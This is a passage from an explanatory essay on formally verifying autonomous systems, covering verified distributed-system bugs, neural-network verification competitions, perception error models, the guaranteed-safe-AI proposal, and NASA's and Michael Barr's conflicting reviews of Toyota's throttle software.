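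### Where verified systems had their bugs

A model can also miss behaviours for reasons other than closed modules. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The proofs for these systems went further than those in most of the projects described so far, because they covered the servers' running code. Fonseca and colleagues still found 16 bugs.

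Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Five of these show the pattern:

| System | Assumption | What can happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapar | Each message arrives exactly once | The network duplicates a message | An old update overwrites a newer one |
| Verdi | A client's request arrives in one piece | Part of it arrives first | The server crashes |
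| Verdi | The last log entry on the disk is complete | The server crashes while writing it | The server crashes again at every restart |
| Verdi | If a saved file won't open, it doesn't exist | The operating system is briefly short of memory | The server silently ignores saved data |
| Verdi | There is always enough memory for nested function calls | Another server falls more than 500,000 requests behind | The leading server crashes |

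In each row, the real system can take a step that the developers hadn't allowed for, as with the module that holds its heading. The last bug occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified program. The proof was correct about what that code computes, but it didn't cover how much memory the computation needs.

Three further bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program. The remaining two were in specifications. IronFleet's servers have a mechanism that stops them from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the mechanism. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and that their definition of correctness didn't include it. In Chapar, a sample program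 checked a condition that it had already tested to reach that point, so the check could never fail.

The study is also good evidence in favour of verification. Over more than eight months, the researchers looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers agree on their data, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such errors. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed bugs, but the proofs seem to have removed errors only from the parts they covered.

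Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs by reading the source code and specifications, working out which assumptions the developers had made, and writing tests to break those assumptions. The parts that contained the bugs were typically a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Knowing where to look, they built a testing tool that detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Without the code, which someone checking a commercial product may not have, they would have had to guess, for example, that Verdi confuses a file it can't open with a file that doesn't exist.

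The gap is wider when developers verify a design and then write the program by hand. Antithesis, which sells software testing, makes this point in *finding bugs in raft implementations*, about Raft, a protocol that Verdi also uses. It considers a formal specification a great starting point but says the finished code is only as reliable as the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Antithesis has an interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues' results support it even for systems with much stronger proofs.

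### Assumptions about the world

The drone's engineers have to model a town, which is harder than modelling a server's network because they can't look up how a town behaves. They usually begin by fixing an operating domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as daylight, wind below some speed and usable satellite reception. The model can then leave out only what is irrelevant to the property being checked or impossible within that domain.

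Some specifications can't be met without such assumptions. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore, where one driving handbook recommends keeping one metre away from a parked vehicle and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If someone parks badly in a narrow lane beside such a line, a self-driving car can't get past without breaking one of the two rules. Anyone proving that the car always obeys both rules while making progress has to assume that nobody parks there.

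Domains can also differ so much that a guarantee for one is useless in another. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite positioning is never available. If such a drone gets into trouble, it has to retrace its path and land safely. The delivery drone's rule of landing as soon as it loses satellite reception would keep a mine drone on the ground.

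Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, start from the premise that the "open world" where autonomous systems operate can't be fully specified. They propose that regulators approve a system for particular uses in particular contexts and revise those approvals as evidence comes in, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs in stages. In their example, a delivery drone that loses its wireless connection must land where it is, and might land on a delivery robot driving below. The usual analysis needs a complete model with known probabilities, so they leave some probabilities open as parameters.

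A small calculation shows what this can achieve. Let p be the probability of losing the connection at each step of a 20-step flight, and assume that the robot is in the drone's landing square with probability 1/100. The probability of a collision is

(1 − (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>) / 100

This is about 1 in 5,000 in a suburb with p = 0.001 and about 1 in 300 in a city centre with p = 0.02. If the regulator accepts 1 in 1,000, the drone may fly wherever p is below about 0.005. The safety proof then depends on a condition that someone can check by measuring p on each street.

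The 1/100 probability is the weak point because it assumes that the robot moves at random. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest requiring the drone to be safe under this assumption, since the designer may have no control over the robot and no model of it. A robot that serves the same customers, however, will tend to be on the same streets as the drone, so the true probability could be many times higher. Requiring safety for every possible movement of the robot would be more cautious and would cover this case. But it would also include a robot that always stays under the drone, and the guaranteed probability of safety would then fall to the probability that the drone never has to land early.

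Joseph Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, is sceptical about how far design-time guarantees can go. In *Autonomous Systems* (2018), he describes the established approach, which has two steps. First, engineers prove that the system works under nominal conditions, with flawless sensors and a reliable, fairly predictable environment. Then they list everything that could go wrong and add a way to detect and recover from each event. He sees three obstacles to the first step: engineers have to translate high-level goals into requirements they can check, build faithful models of systems with physical parts, and treat machine-learning components as black boxes.

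Sifakis objects to the second step because the list of situations never ends. He reproduces a typology of 37 situations that precede crashes of cars and other light vehicles, which covers 99.4 per cent of 5,942,000 cases. About 36,000 crashes remain uncovered, and one of the 37 categories is "Other". Another is "Vehicle failure", which engineers would have to break down much further before they could plan a response. Sifakis concludes that the analysis has to be symbolic and conservative instead of a list of cases. He wants systems that adapt to problems as they arise, but adds that the conditions for designing them rigorously are far from in place.

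The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second half has the same problem as the drone's flight controller, because a conservative description of everything that can happen on a road may include events that no car can survive. Conservative analysis works where a loose limit is enough, as with the drone that is on the ground within two steps. Farrell and colleagues, writing eight years after Sifakis, still list unpredictable physical environments and black-box components among the main challenges for verification.

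### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal of this kind concerns AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, suggest developing advanced AI with three additional components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple, to pursue the idea.

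For a delivery drone, the world model would contain the wind, the battery and the reception, and the proof would resemble those already described. The proposal is harder to assess for an AI system that could design organisms or influence markets, for instance.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. He argues that the most serious threats, such as an engineered virus, involve processes far too complex to model, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time to help.

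The first objection is correct but largely consistent with the proposal, whose guarantees are explicitly relative to the world model. That model is supposed to represent its own uncertainty, including cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Some supporters would add monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation.

The second objection is strongest against a model that has to predict events in detail, and the simulation conditions show that a proof doesn't always need one. To prove that a laboratory machine never produces a genetic sequence on a prohibited list, engineers need a model of the machine and its software, but not of the human immune system. The difficulty returns with a broader specification, such as "the machine never produces anything that causes an epidemic", because the world model then has to limit what an unknown sequence can do to people. If the model allows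 any effect, the proof fails for every sequence not known to be harmless. If it allows only the effects that biologists expect, the proof depends on biologists having anticipated every possible effect. Such guarantees therefore seem realistic for machines with narrow tasks and clear physical limits, but much less so for preventing harm in general.

### Formal models written by language models

The labour involved has been another obstacle. The Remote Agent's verifiers spent six weeks building a model that took less than a week to check. Language models can now do part of this work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave them formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny (the language used for IronFleet), 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. On a narrower task, completing proofs for Dafny programs,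 the best result rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Newer systems will probably do better.

A proof checker rejects every incorrect proof, so a language model's mistakes in a proof waste time but don't create a false theorem. However, the checker doesn't detect behaviour missing from the model of the system. If a language model describes the drone and omits the mode that holds the heading, the description is still a valid model, and the checker will accept a correct proof about it.

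*SysMoBench* (2025), by Qian Cheng and colleagues, tests this harder task. Language models receive the source code of real systems, including implementations of the Raft protocol, and have to write TLA+ models of them. Automatic checks then test whether each TLA+ model is free of syntax errors, runs, has the properties it should have, and agrees with the code's behaviour. The last check comes closest to the simulation condition, but it compares the model only with recorded runs, so a rare mode may be missing from both. To rule that out, someone has to prove that the model covers every step the code can take. A language model can help write that proof too, provided it has the code.

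For the closed flight controller, a language model, like a human engineer, would have only the manual and the drone's behaviour in test flights to work from. It might well suggest that some flight controllers hold their heading when they lose reception, and a tester could then check for that. But even if the drone landed in every test, that wouldn't prove its controller has no such mode.

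## Components learned from data

Learned components are parts whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules. Most are neural networks, and many autonomous systems use one to interpret camera images. For example, the delivery drone might use a network to detect whether a person is standing at the landing site. A closed flight controller is hard to verify because its buyer can't see the code, but a neural network can be hard to verify even for the engineers who trained it and have full access to it.

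Such a network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. In a common design, it then replaces a negative sum with zero. This operation, max(0, x), is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". The weights and the arrangement of the layers form a complete model of the network, so anyone who has them can calculate its answer to any image, apart from rounding differences between computers.

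A proof, however, has to cover all images at once. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once we fix which units do which, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyse, but 300 units allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> such patterns, about 10<sup>90</sup>. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

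### No formula for "person"

Even with unlimited computing time, the drone's engineers would need a specification to check the network against. That would require a formula that separates images with a person from images without one, and they trained a network because they couldn't write such a formula.

The usual substitute is local robustness. The engineers take an image x that a human has labelled, and require the network N to give the same answer for every image that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel value:

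|x′<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε for every pixel value i ⇒ N(x′) = N(x)

This is precise enough to prove, but it covers only one photograph and its near-copies. Another photograph of the same person, taken a step to the left, usually lies far outside the region, so even thousands of such proofs would not show that the network detects people.

The problem is much smaller when the inputs are physical quantities. If a network receives distances, angles and speeds, engineers can write a requirement such as "if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, never advise 'clear of conflict'", and it covers every such situation.

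### Proving a bound for two ReLUs

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input, two ReLUs and one output. Their equations for it amount to

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x), h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −x), y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>

so the output is the size of x without its sign. (They describe it as returning x unchanged, which is true only if x isn't negative.) Let x be the drone's sideways distance from its route, between −1 and 1 squares, and y the force with which it steers back. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

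The simplest method passes the whole input interval through the network. If x lies in [−1, 1], then h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> each lie in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that both units depend on the same x and can't both be 1.

The tool can now split the problem at x = 0:

- If x is in [0, 1], the second unit outputs 0, so y = x and lies in [0, 1].
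- If x is in [−1, 0], the first unit outputs 0, so y = −x and lies in [0, 1].

The cases together cover every input, so y is at most 1, which proves the property. If the engineers had asked for y ≤ 0.8, the same analysis would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 1.

Each split can double the work, so good tools split as little as possible. One way is to replace each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. Between −1 and 1, h<sub>1</sub> is at most (1 + x)/2 and h<sub>2</sub> is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these two bounds, x cancels, so y ≤ 1 without any split. In larger networks the bounds are usually somewhat loose, and the tool splits only the units that make them loose.

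Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids splits in another way. It treats the network as a system of linear equations and inequalities and looks for an input that violates the property, at first allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input. It then repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits a unit only after five repairs have failed to settle it. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the tightened bounds often determined the rest.

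### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's table of advice took up more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers tried 45 networks as a possible replacement that needs less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs, five inputs (such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft) and five outputs, one for each piece of advice.

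Ten properties, some of which applied to many of the networks, required 171 checks. Reluplex proved that the property held in 130 of them, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. Checking one property of a single network took 50 hours.

Thirty-five of the 36 violations concerned the same property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks violated it because they tend to repeat their previous advice, which Katz and colleagues report was later found to be acceptable. Most of the violations therefore reflected an error in the specification rather than in the networks, even though the inputs were physical quantities and the networks had a table to imitate.

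Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 teams with 13 tools. Three of those tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with at most 116 seconds per check. The checks included the one single-network property that Reluplex hadn't been able to decide.

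The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines enclosing lines with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition, or 94 per cent. "Settled" includes counterexamples, and the results vary greatly between networks:

| Network | Weights and constants | Checks | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
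| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor camera classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't decide whether a proof succeeds. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, which use the design behind today's language models. Yet the winner proved every property of the large network and only 62 per cent of the transformers' properties. Some of the checks on the large network allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose in straight lines than a ReLU, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer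 checks for the competition, left out the easy cases. Because transformers are so difficult to verify, the team also cut them down to two or three layers, and these small transformers classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

The regions are also often tiny. The indoor camera classifiers have to recognise an object while the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A hovering drone moves much more than that between two images.

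Verifiers still give wrong answers. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and so couldn't guarantee its results. In 2026 the organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They recorded none from Vibecheck, which came second and was built in two months by developers using an AI coding agent. But the organisers can usually expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks. The α,β-CROWN team had removed the cases in which it could find counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other networks.

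All of these proofs need the network's weights. In the two-ReLU example, the intervals, lines and splits all come from the numbers 1 and −1 in the network's equations. One entrant, SobolBox, doesn't use the weights. It feeds the network many inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs. Its developer states that when it reports a property as proved, the result is "high-confidence but unsound". Three additional ReLUs can add a spike of any height to the steering network, narrow enough to fit between two sampled inputs. SobolBox may miss this spike, whereas a tool that uses the weights will account for it.

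### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

A proof about a neural network alone doesn't show that the machine it controls is safe. The network's output affects how the machine moves, the movement affects the next camera image, and errors can build up as this loop repeats. To verify the whole loop, engineers need a model of what the camera sees, and nobody has a formula for that.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid the problem by removing the camera and the network from the model. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its errors.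 For the heading, which they divided into three classes, the counts give these probabilities:

| True class | Network reports 0 | Network reports 1 | Network reports 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The network is right about 70 per cent of the time. In the model, a random draw from the table takes the place of the camera and the network. If α(s, y) is the probability that the network reports y in state s, g the controller's rule and f the movement of the aircraft, the probability of a step from s to s′ is

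P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), summed over all y with f(s, g(y)) = s′

This is an ordinary probabilistic model that PRISM can use to calculate the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The table stays the same size however large the network is, and measuring it requires only black-box access. The researchers also added a check that rejects suspicious images. The check passed 82 per cent of the images, but it required access to the network's internals.

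The guarantee now depends on the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions don't change after the measurement. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report that TaxiNet estimated the heading class correctly in 91.25 per cent of cases on a set of bright images, but in only 53.87 per cent on a set of dark ones. If errors are independent from one image to the next, the chance of three wrong readings in a row is about 1 in 1,500 in bright light and 1 in 10 in the dark.

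Mixing the two sets into one table can make the result too optimistic. With equal numbers of bright and dark images, the average error rate is 27 per cent, and the model would give a 1 in 48 chance of three errors in a row. If half of all journeys take place entirely in the dark, the true figure is about 1 in 20, because the errors cluster in those journeys. Watson and colleagues therefore measure a separate table for each condition and derive bounds that hold for any order of bright and dark stretches, so the developer needn't predict when the light will change. Someone still has to think of darkness as a condition and collect images of it, and the method would not reveal that another condition, such as fog, was missing.

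The zero in the table is another weak point. The network did not report class 2 for any of the 2,101 images in class 1, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. But the data are also compatible with an error rate of about 1 in 700. The model may therefore leave out something the system can do, as with the flight controller's undocumented mode. Păsăreanu and colleagues partly compensate with a tool that uses the number of images to calculate a confidence interval for the final probability.

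Other researchers replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition entry for a taxiing aircraft in which the generator receives the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, then passes an image to the steering network. The combined network has only four inputs, so a tool can examine whole ranges of positions instead of only images close to one photograph. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges. A generator trained only on images from sunny days may never produce a wet taxiway, and nothing in the proof would show that this case was missing.

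### Driving models and language models

The taxiing network is also a small example of an end-to-end model, which turns images directly into control commands. The network and its generator have 203,000 weights and constants in total. α,β-CROWN was used to check 60 properties, each requiring the steering command to stay close to a simple linear formula within a certain range of positions. It proved 59 and refuted the other. These results are a useful step towards a proof about the aircraft's path, but they don't establish that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

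The quadrotor controller in the competition comes closer to a guarantee about motion. The tools had to show that a measure of the drone's distance from steady flight decreases at every step, and they settled all 80 checks. But the drone in this proof is itself a small network trained to imitate a real drone's motion in two dimensions, so the theorem applies to the controller and that network.

VNN-COMP doesn't include everything researchers have proved, but it gives a fair idea of what general-purpose tools can handle in 2026. None of its networks is a full-scale driving model or a language model that controls a machine. Watson and colleagues say that perception networks have millions or billions of weights, while verification works only on networks of modest size. They can analyse larger networks with error tables, but the table for an end-to-end driving model would be too large. The right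 command depends on the other road users, so the table needs a row for every arrangement of them. Five road users with ten possible positions each give 100,000 rows. At 2,000 images per row, roughly the number in TaxiNet's rarest heading class, the developer would need 200 million labelled images.

For language, the proofs are far from covering a controller. The competition's example is a sentence classifier meant to recognise, for instance, when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The researchers rephrased each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The tools proved this for 39 per cent of the boxes and found counterexamples in the rest. Nothing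 has been proved about the language model that produces the numbers, so a new phrasing may fall outside the box.

If a language model flew the delivery drone, a proof would also have to cover long sequences of words or commands, because each one the model chose would become part of the input for the next. The engineers would have to define which instructions from a customer count as legitimate, which is at least as hard as defining "person".

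### Proving the whole system or a small part of it

Farrell and colleagues write that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". They describe a trade-off: rule-based decision software is often easier to verify, but learned software copes better with large problems. The evidence supports the conclusion that a machine with learned parts can't have a proof as a whole when those parts are large networks that interpret images or language. Engineers can't specify what such a network should do, verification tools can't analyse it at full size, and representing it by a table of its errors makes the guarantee statistical.

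Others conclude that engineers should leave the learned part unproved and verify a small part around it. In the model, the learned part can then do anything, as the closed flight controller can. Suppose a language model plans the drone's route, and a short program rejects every route that comes within two squares of the no-fly zone. The engineers can prove that no such route gets past the program, whatever the language model proposes. They can't prove that the parcel arrives, since the language model might propose only routes that the program rejects. The engineers of an underwater vehicle that Farrell and colleagues describe combined several approaches. They separately verified the networks that interpret its sonar, analysed parts of the control loop, and added monitors for use during missions.

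This works well for the no-fly zone and the battery, because the checking program needs only a position and a charge level, which ordinary sensors supply. It doesn't work for the person on the landing site, because only the camera network can detect the person, and a verified program that relies on the network's output is no more reliable than the network.

The engineers can at least calculate how accurate the network must be. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest treating a perception module's error rate as an unknown parameter in early models. Suppose someone is standing on the landing site in one delivery out of 100, the network misses a person in an image with probability q, and the drone lands if three images in a row look clear. If the errors are independent, the probability of landing on someone is q³/100. To keep it below one in a million, q must be below about 0.046, and about 65 test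 images of people without a single miss would support that with 95 per cent confidence. But a person in dark clothes on dark ground may be invisible in all three images. If a miss in one image always means a miss in all three, q must be below 0.0001, and the engineers need about 30,000 images without a miss. The model checker can calculate both limits, but the engineers need data to determine which one applies.

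## What access verification needs, and how proprietary software limits it

The engineers who trained the drone's camera network can look up its weights, collect more images and ask each other what the software is supposed to do, but an independent tester can do only what the developer permits. A proof needs several things besides source code, which is the usual focus of discussions about access, and it can fail if any one of them is missing.

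### What the verifier needs from the developer

To prove that the delivery drone stays out of the no-fly zone, an outside verifier has to state the property, build a model, show that the model covers every step the real system can take, run the search, and interpret any counterexample.

| What the verifier needs | What it is for | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Stating the property | The proof may establish something nobody asked for |
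| Design documents | Finding the modules and the connections between them | Nobody can justify leaving a module out of the model |
| Source code | Writing the model's steps and comparing them with the program's | Nobody can show that the model covers every real step |
| Compiler and hardware details | Carrying the result over to the machine that runs the code | The proof ignores delays, memory limits and translation errors |
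| Learned weights | Calculating bounds on a network's output | The verifier can only sample inputs |
| Internal signals during tests | Comparing the model's state with the real one | A mismatch stays hidden until it changes the drone's movements |
| Engineers who answer questions | Learning facts and intentions that no document records | Guesses enter the proof as assumptions |

Some of these have substitutes. The verifier can take the no-fly rule from the aviation authority. The verifier can also analyze machine code instead of source code, because machine code also determines every step the program takes, and some tools can read it directly. But machine code usually lacks the names and comments that show which number is the battery charge, so somebody has to work that out again.

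Hardware details are easy to overlook. Suppose a drone's source code commands a landing as soon as reception fails, but a heavily loaded processor takes three seconds to reach that command. At 10 metres per second, the drone flies another 30 metres in that time. A model in which the landing begins at once leaves out those 30 metres, and no one could find the omission by reading the source code alone.

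Internal signals are useful even to a verifier who has the code. When the drone descends, an observer on the ground can't tell whether it is in landing mode or emergency mode. A recording of the internal mode signal shows which mode it is in, and may also reveal a mode change that the model doesn't allow.

### NASA's review of Toyota's throttle software

In 2010, government engineers got almost everything on this list for a commercial product. Drivers had reported unintended acceleration in their Toyota cars, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA to look for a cause in the electronics. Toyota had replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle (the valve that lets air into the engine) with sensors, a motor and software. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, published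 in 2011, documents both the engineers' access and their results.

The software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010, mainly on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, which had more than 280,000 lines of code. According to NASA, Toyota kept the code at its own building in Torrance, California, and at its lawyers' offices in San Jose, and the team agreed not to take any of it away. Toyota supplied the computers, the compiler and software for translating Japanese documents. It also flew in its specialists, usually for a week or two at a time, and made engineers available from Denso, the supplier that wrote the detailed software. New questions went to Japan in a conference call each evening, and engineers there worked on them overnight. The team submitted more than 100 requests.

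The engineers searched for coding errors with three static analysis tools (Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno) and the warnings of a standard compiler. They built executable models of the control functions in MATLAB and used aiT to calculate how long individual tasks could take. They also used SPIN, whose creator, Gerard Holzmann, was on the team.

Ideally, they would have modelled the complete throttle control and checked a property such as "the throttle is never wide open unless the driver has fully pressed the accelerator". In the notation used for the drone, this is

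G(wideopen implies pedaldown)

A violation would have been a strong candidate for the cause. But the model would also have needed a description of everything the software can receive from the rest of the car. Manufacturers often have one from their own simulations, but Toyota's engineers said they had run no such simulations for the 2005 Camry, and the team didn't have time to build an environment model from scratch. A right of access would not have filled this gap, which was the biggest one, because the description didn't exist.

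The team built six smaller models instead. SPIN verified three of them but couldn't finish analysing a fourth, which described how the software learns the pedal's released position. The other two, one for the sensor inputs and one for the signal that drives the throttle motor, showed possible problems. NASA attributes these to unrealistic delays and says none could be tied to unintended acceleration.

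One of the verified models concerned interrupts. When a task changed data shared with other tasks, Toyota's software briefly switched off interrupts so that no other task could run during the change. Sometimes it did this inside code that had already switched them off, where a mistake could have switched them back on too early. SPIN confirmed in a fraction of a second that only one task at a time can be in the protected code. This result holds wherever the software uses the protection, but it doesn't show that the software uses it everywhere it should. The program had 9,273 shared variables. The team estimated that a thorough manual check would take 17 to 34 weeks, and the whole study lasted about 17 weeks. Toyota said its own engineers had done such a check, and NASA's engineers found no discrepancies in a small random sample.

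Toyota withheld the details of its processor as a trade secret, so the team had to use a similar standard processor in aiT. They thought this was unlikely to distort the times by more than 20 per cent. Every task that the tool managed to analyse needed less than 10 per cent of the time available, so withholding the details made little difference to those results.

The answers from Toyota's engineers mattered more, because aiT couldn't analyse any of the selected tasks without help. For one task, the engineers told the team that a certain loop should run at most 20 times. Another task used recursion, with functions calling each other in a circle. The team couldn't use Toyota's specification to derive the limits that aiT needed, so it left that task out of the timing analysis.

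In the vehicle tests, NASA also couldn't monitor what happened inside the engine computer, so the engineers compared their models with the computer's outward responses.

NASA's team found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software* reports that the team's leader, Michael Kirsch, told the public NASA had found "no evidence" of an electronic malfunction behind the large accelerations. NASA is more cautious in its own report, writing that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing can prove a modern car's software free of errors, and that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

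### The second review

Another team later had the same software for much longer and came to the opposite conclusion. Michael Barr, a specialist in software for embedded computers, appeared as an expert for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Barr (2013), in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, says that he and his colleagues had the code for about 18 months, in a secure room in Maryland and under confidentiality agreements. He contradicts NASA's report on several points:

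| Point | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the stack, the memory for unfinished function calls | At most 1,688 of 4,096 bytes (41 per cent) according to Toyota's tool, which can't handle recursion | 94 per cent in the worst case |
| Memory that detects and corrects its own errors | Present | Absent from the main processor |
| Backup copies of critical variables | The throttle control variables have them | Several lack them, including the target throttle angle |
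| Source code | "Unrestricted access" | Nobody gave NASA the code of the monitor chip |

If the stack overflows, it can overwrite other data. NASA's engineers noted that the recursion made Toyota's figure for stack use unreliable. Barr claims that Toyota had also left out about 350 functions and the memory that the operating system needs to switch between tasks.

Barr's main argument concerns one of the 24 tasks, which he calls Task X. This task calculates the throttle angle from the pedal position and contains all five safety functions that NASA had described. If corrupted memory stops it, another task keeps driving the throttle motor towards the last calculated angle. Barr presents a test in which Task X stopped while the car's cruise control was set to 68 miles per hour. The car accelerated to more than 90, and no safety function intervened for 30 seconds. According to Barr, the monitor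 chip reacts only when the driver's use of the brake changes, so a driver who was already braking when the task stopped would have to release the brake completely before the chip reacted.

Test drivers would rarely come across this situation. Each of the 24 tasks could be running or stopped, which gives 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, combinations, any of which could arise at any point in a journey. Barr calls the number of possible tests effectively infinite. A model checker needs only a rule that lets any task stop at any moment and the property "whenever a task has stopped, a reset follows". A model in which only one task can stop would be enough to examine Task X. If Barr's description is right, the checker would return an endless run in which the driver keeps a foot on the brake and nothing resets the computer. But to build that model, the verifier has to know what the monitor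 chip does.

Toyota apparently didn't have that chip's code either, so it had only black-box access to a part that was supposed to catch faults in the main processor. Barr quotes a Toyota witness, Mr Ishii, who testified that Toyota doesn't receive the source code for its monitor chips or review the software's design. The code belonged to Denso, and Barr's team did see it. NASA's claim of unrestricted access and Barr's statement can therefore both be true if Toyota opened everything it had.

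*Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reports that an Oklahoma court ruled against Toyota on 24 October 2013. A civil court has to find only that a claim is more likely than not, so the ruling doesn't establish what happened in that car. Barr says he can't identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the engine erases the evidence, but he considers an undetected death of Task X more likely than the alternatives.

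Toyota disputed his findings. According to Barr, its expert maintained that the throttle control had several layers of protection and that the monitor chip's brake check was a deliberate safety function. Ishii testified that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether they are important. Barr claims in his slides that Toyota's expert left most of his points unanswered, but he was working for the other side and could be expected to claim this. Still, the disagreements about the memory and the stack are about simple facts that an engineer with the chip and the code could resolve. Confidentiality agreements keep much of the evidence from everyone else.

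The case is good evidence that access to source code isn't enough if the verifier has to take the rest of the system on trust. NASA's team examined the code closely, but if Barr is right, some of what it believed about the hardware was wrong. Barr's team also had about four times as long. Neither team had a complete model of the throttle control, so neither could have proved it safe.

### When the customer is the military

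Military testers can be denied access to a system even though the armed forces, unlike a car regulator, pay for its development. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit organisation that advises the US government, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) write that the programs they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems make decisions. The programs also refused to let testers instrument the systems, in order to protect their algorithms.

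The argument for access starts from the limits of testing. Testers need a model of how a system makes decisions before they can draw conclusions about situations they haven't tried. If they know that a car finds the edge of the road by looking for painted lines, they can infer without testing it that it will fail on a dirt road. If they don't know this, they might wrongly conclude from a hundred good drives on marked roads that the car can handle dirt roads too.

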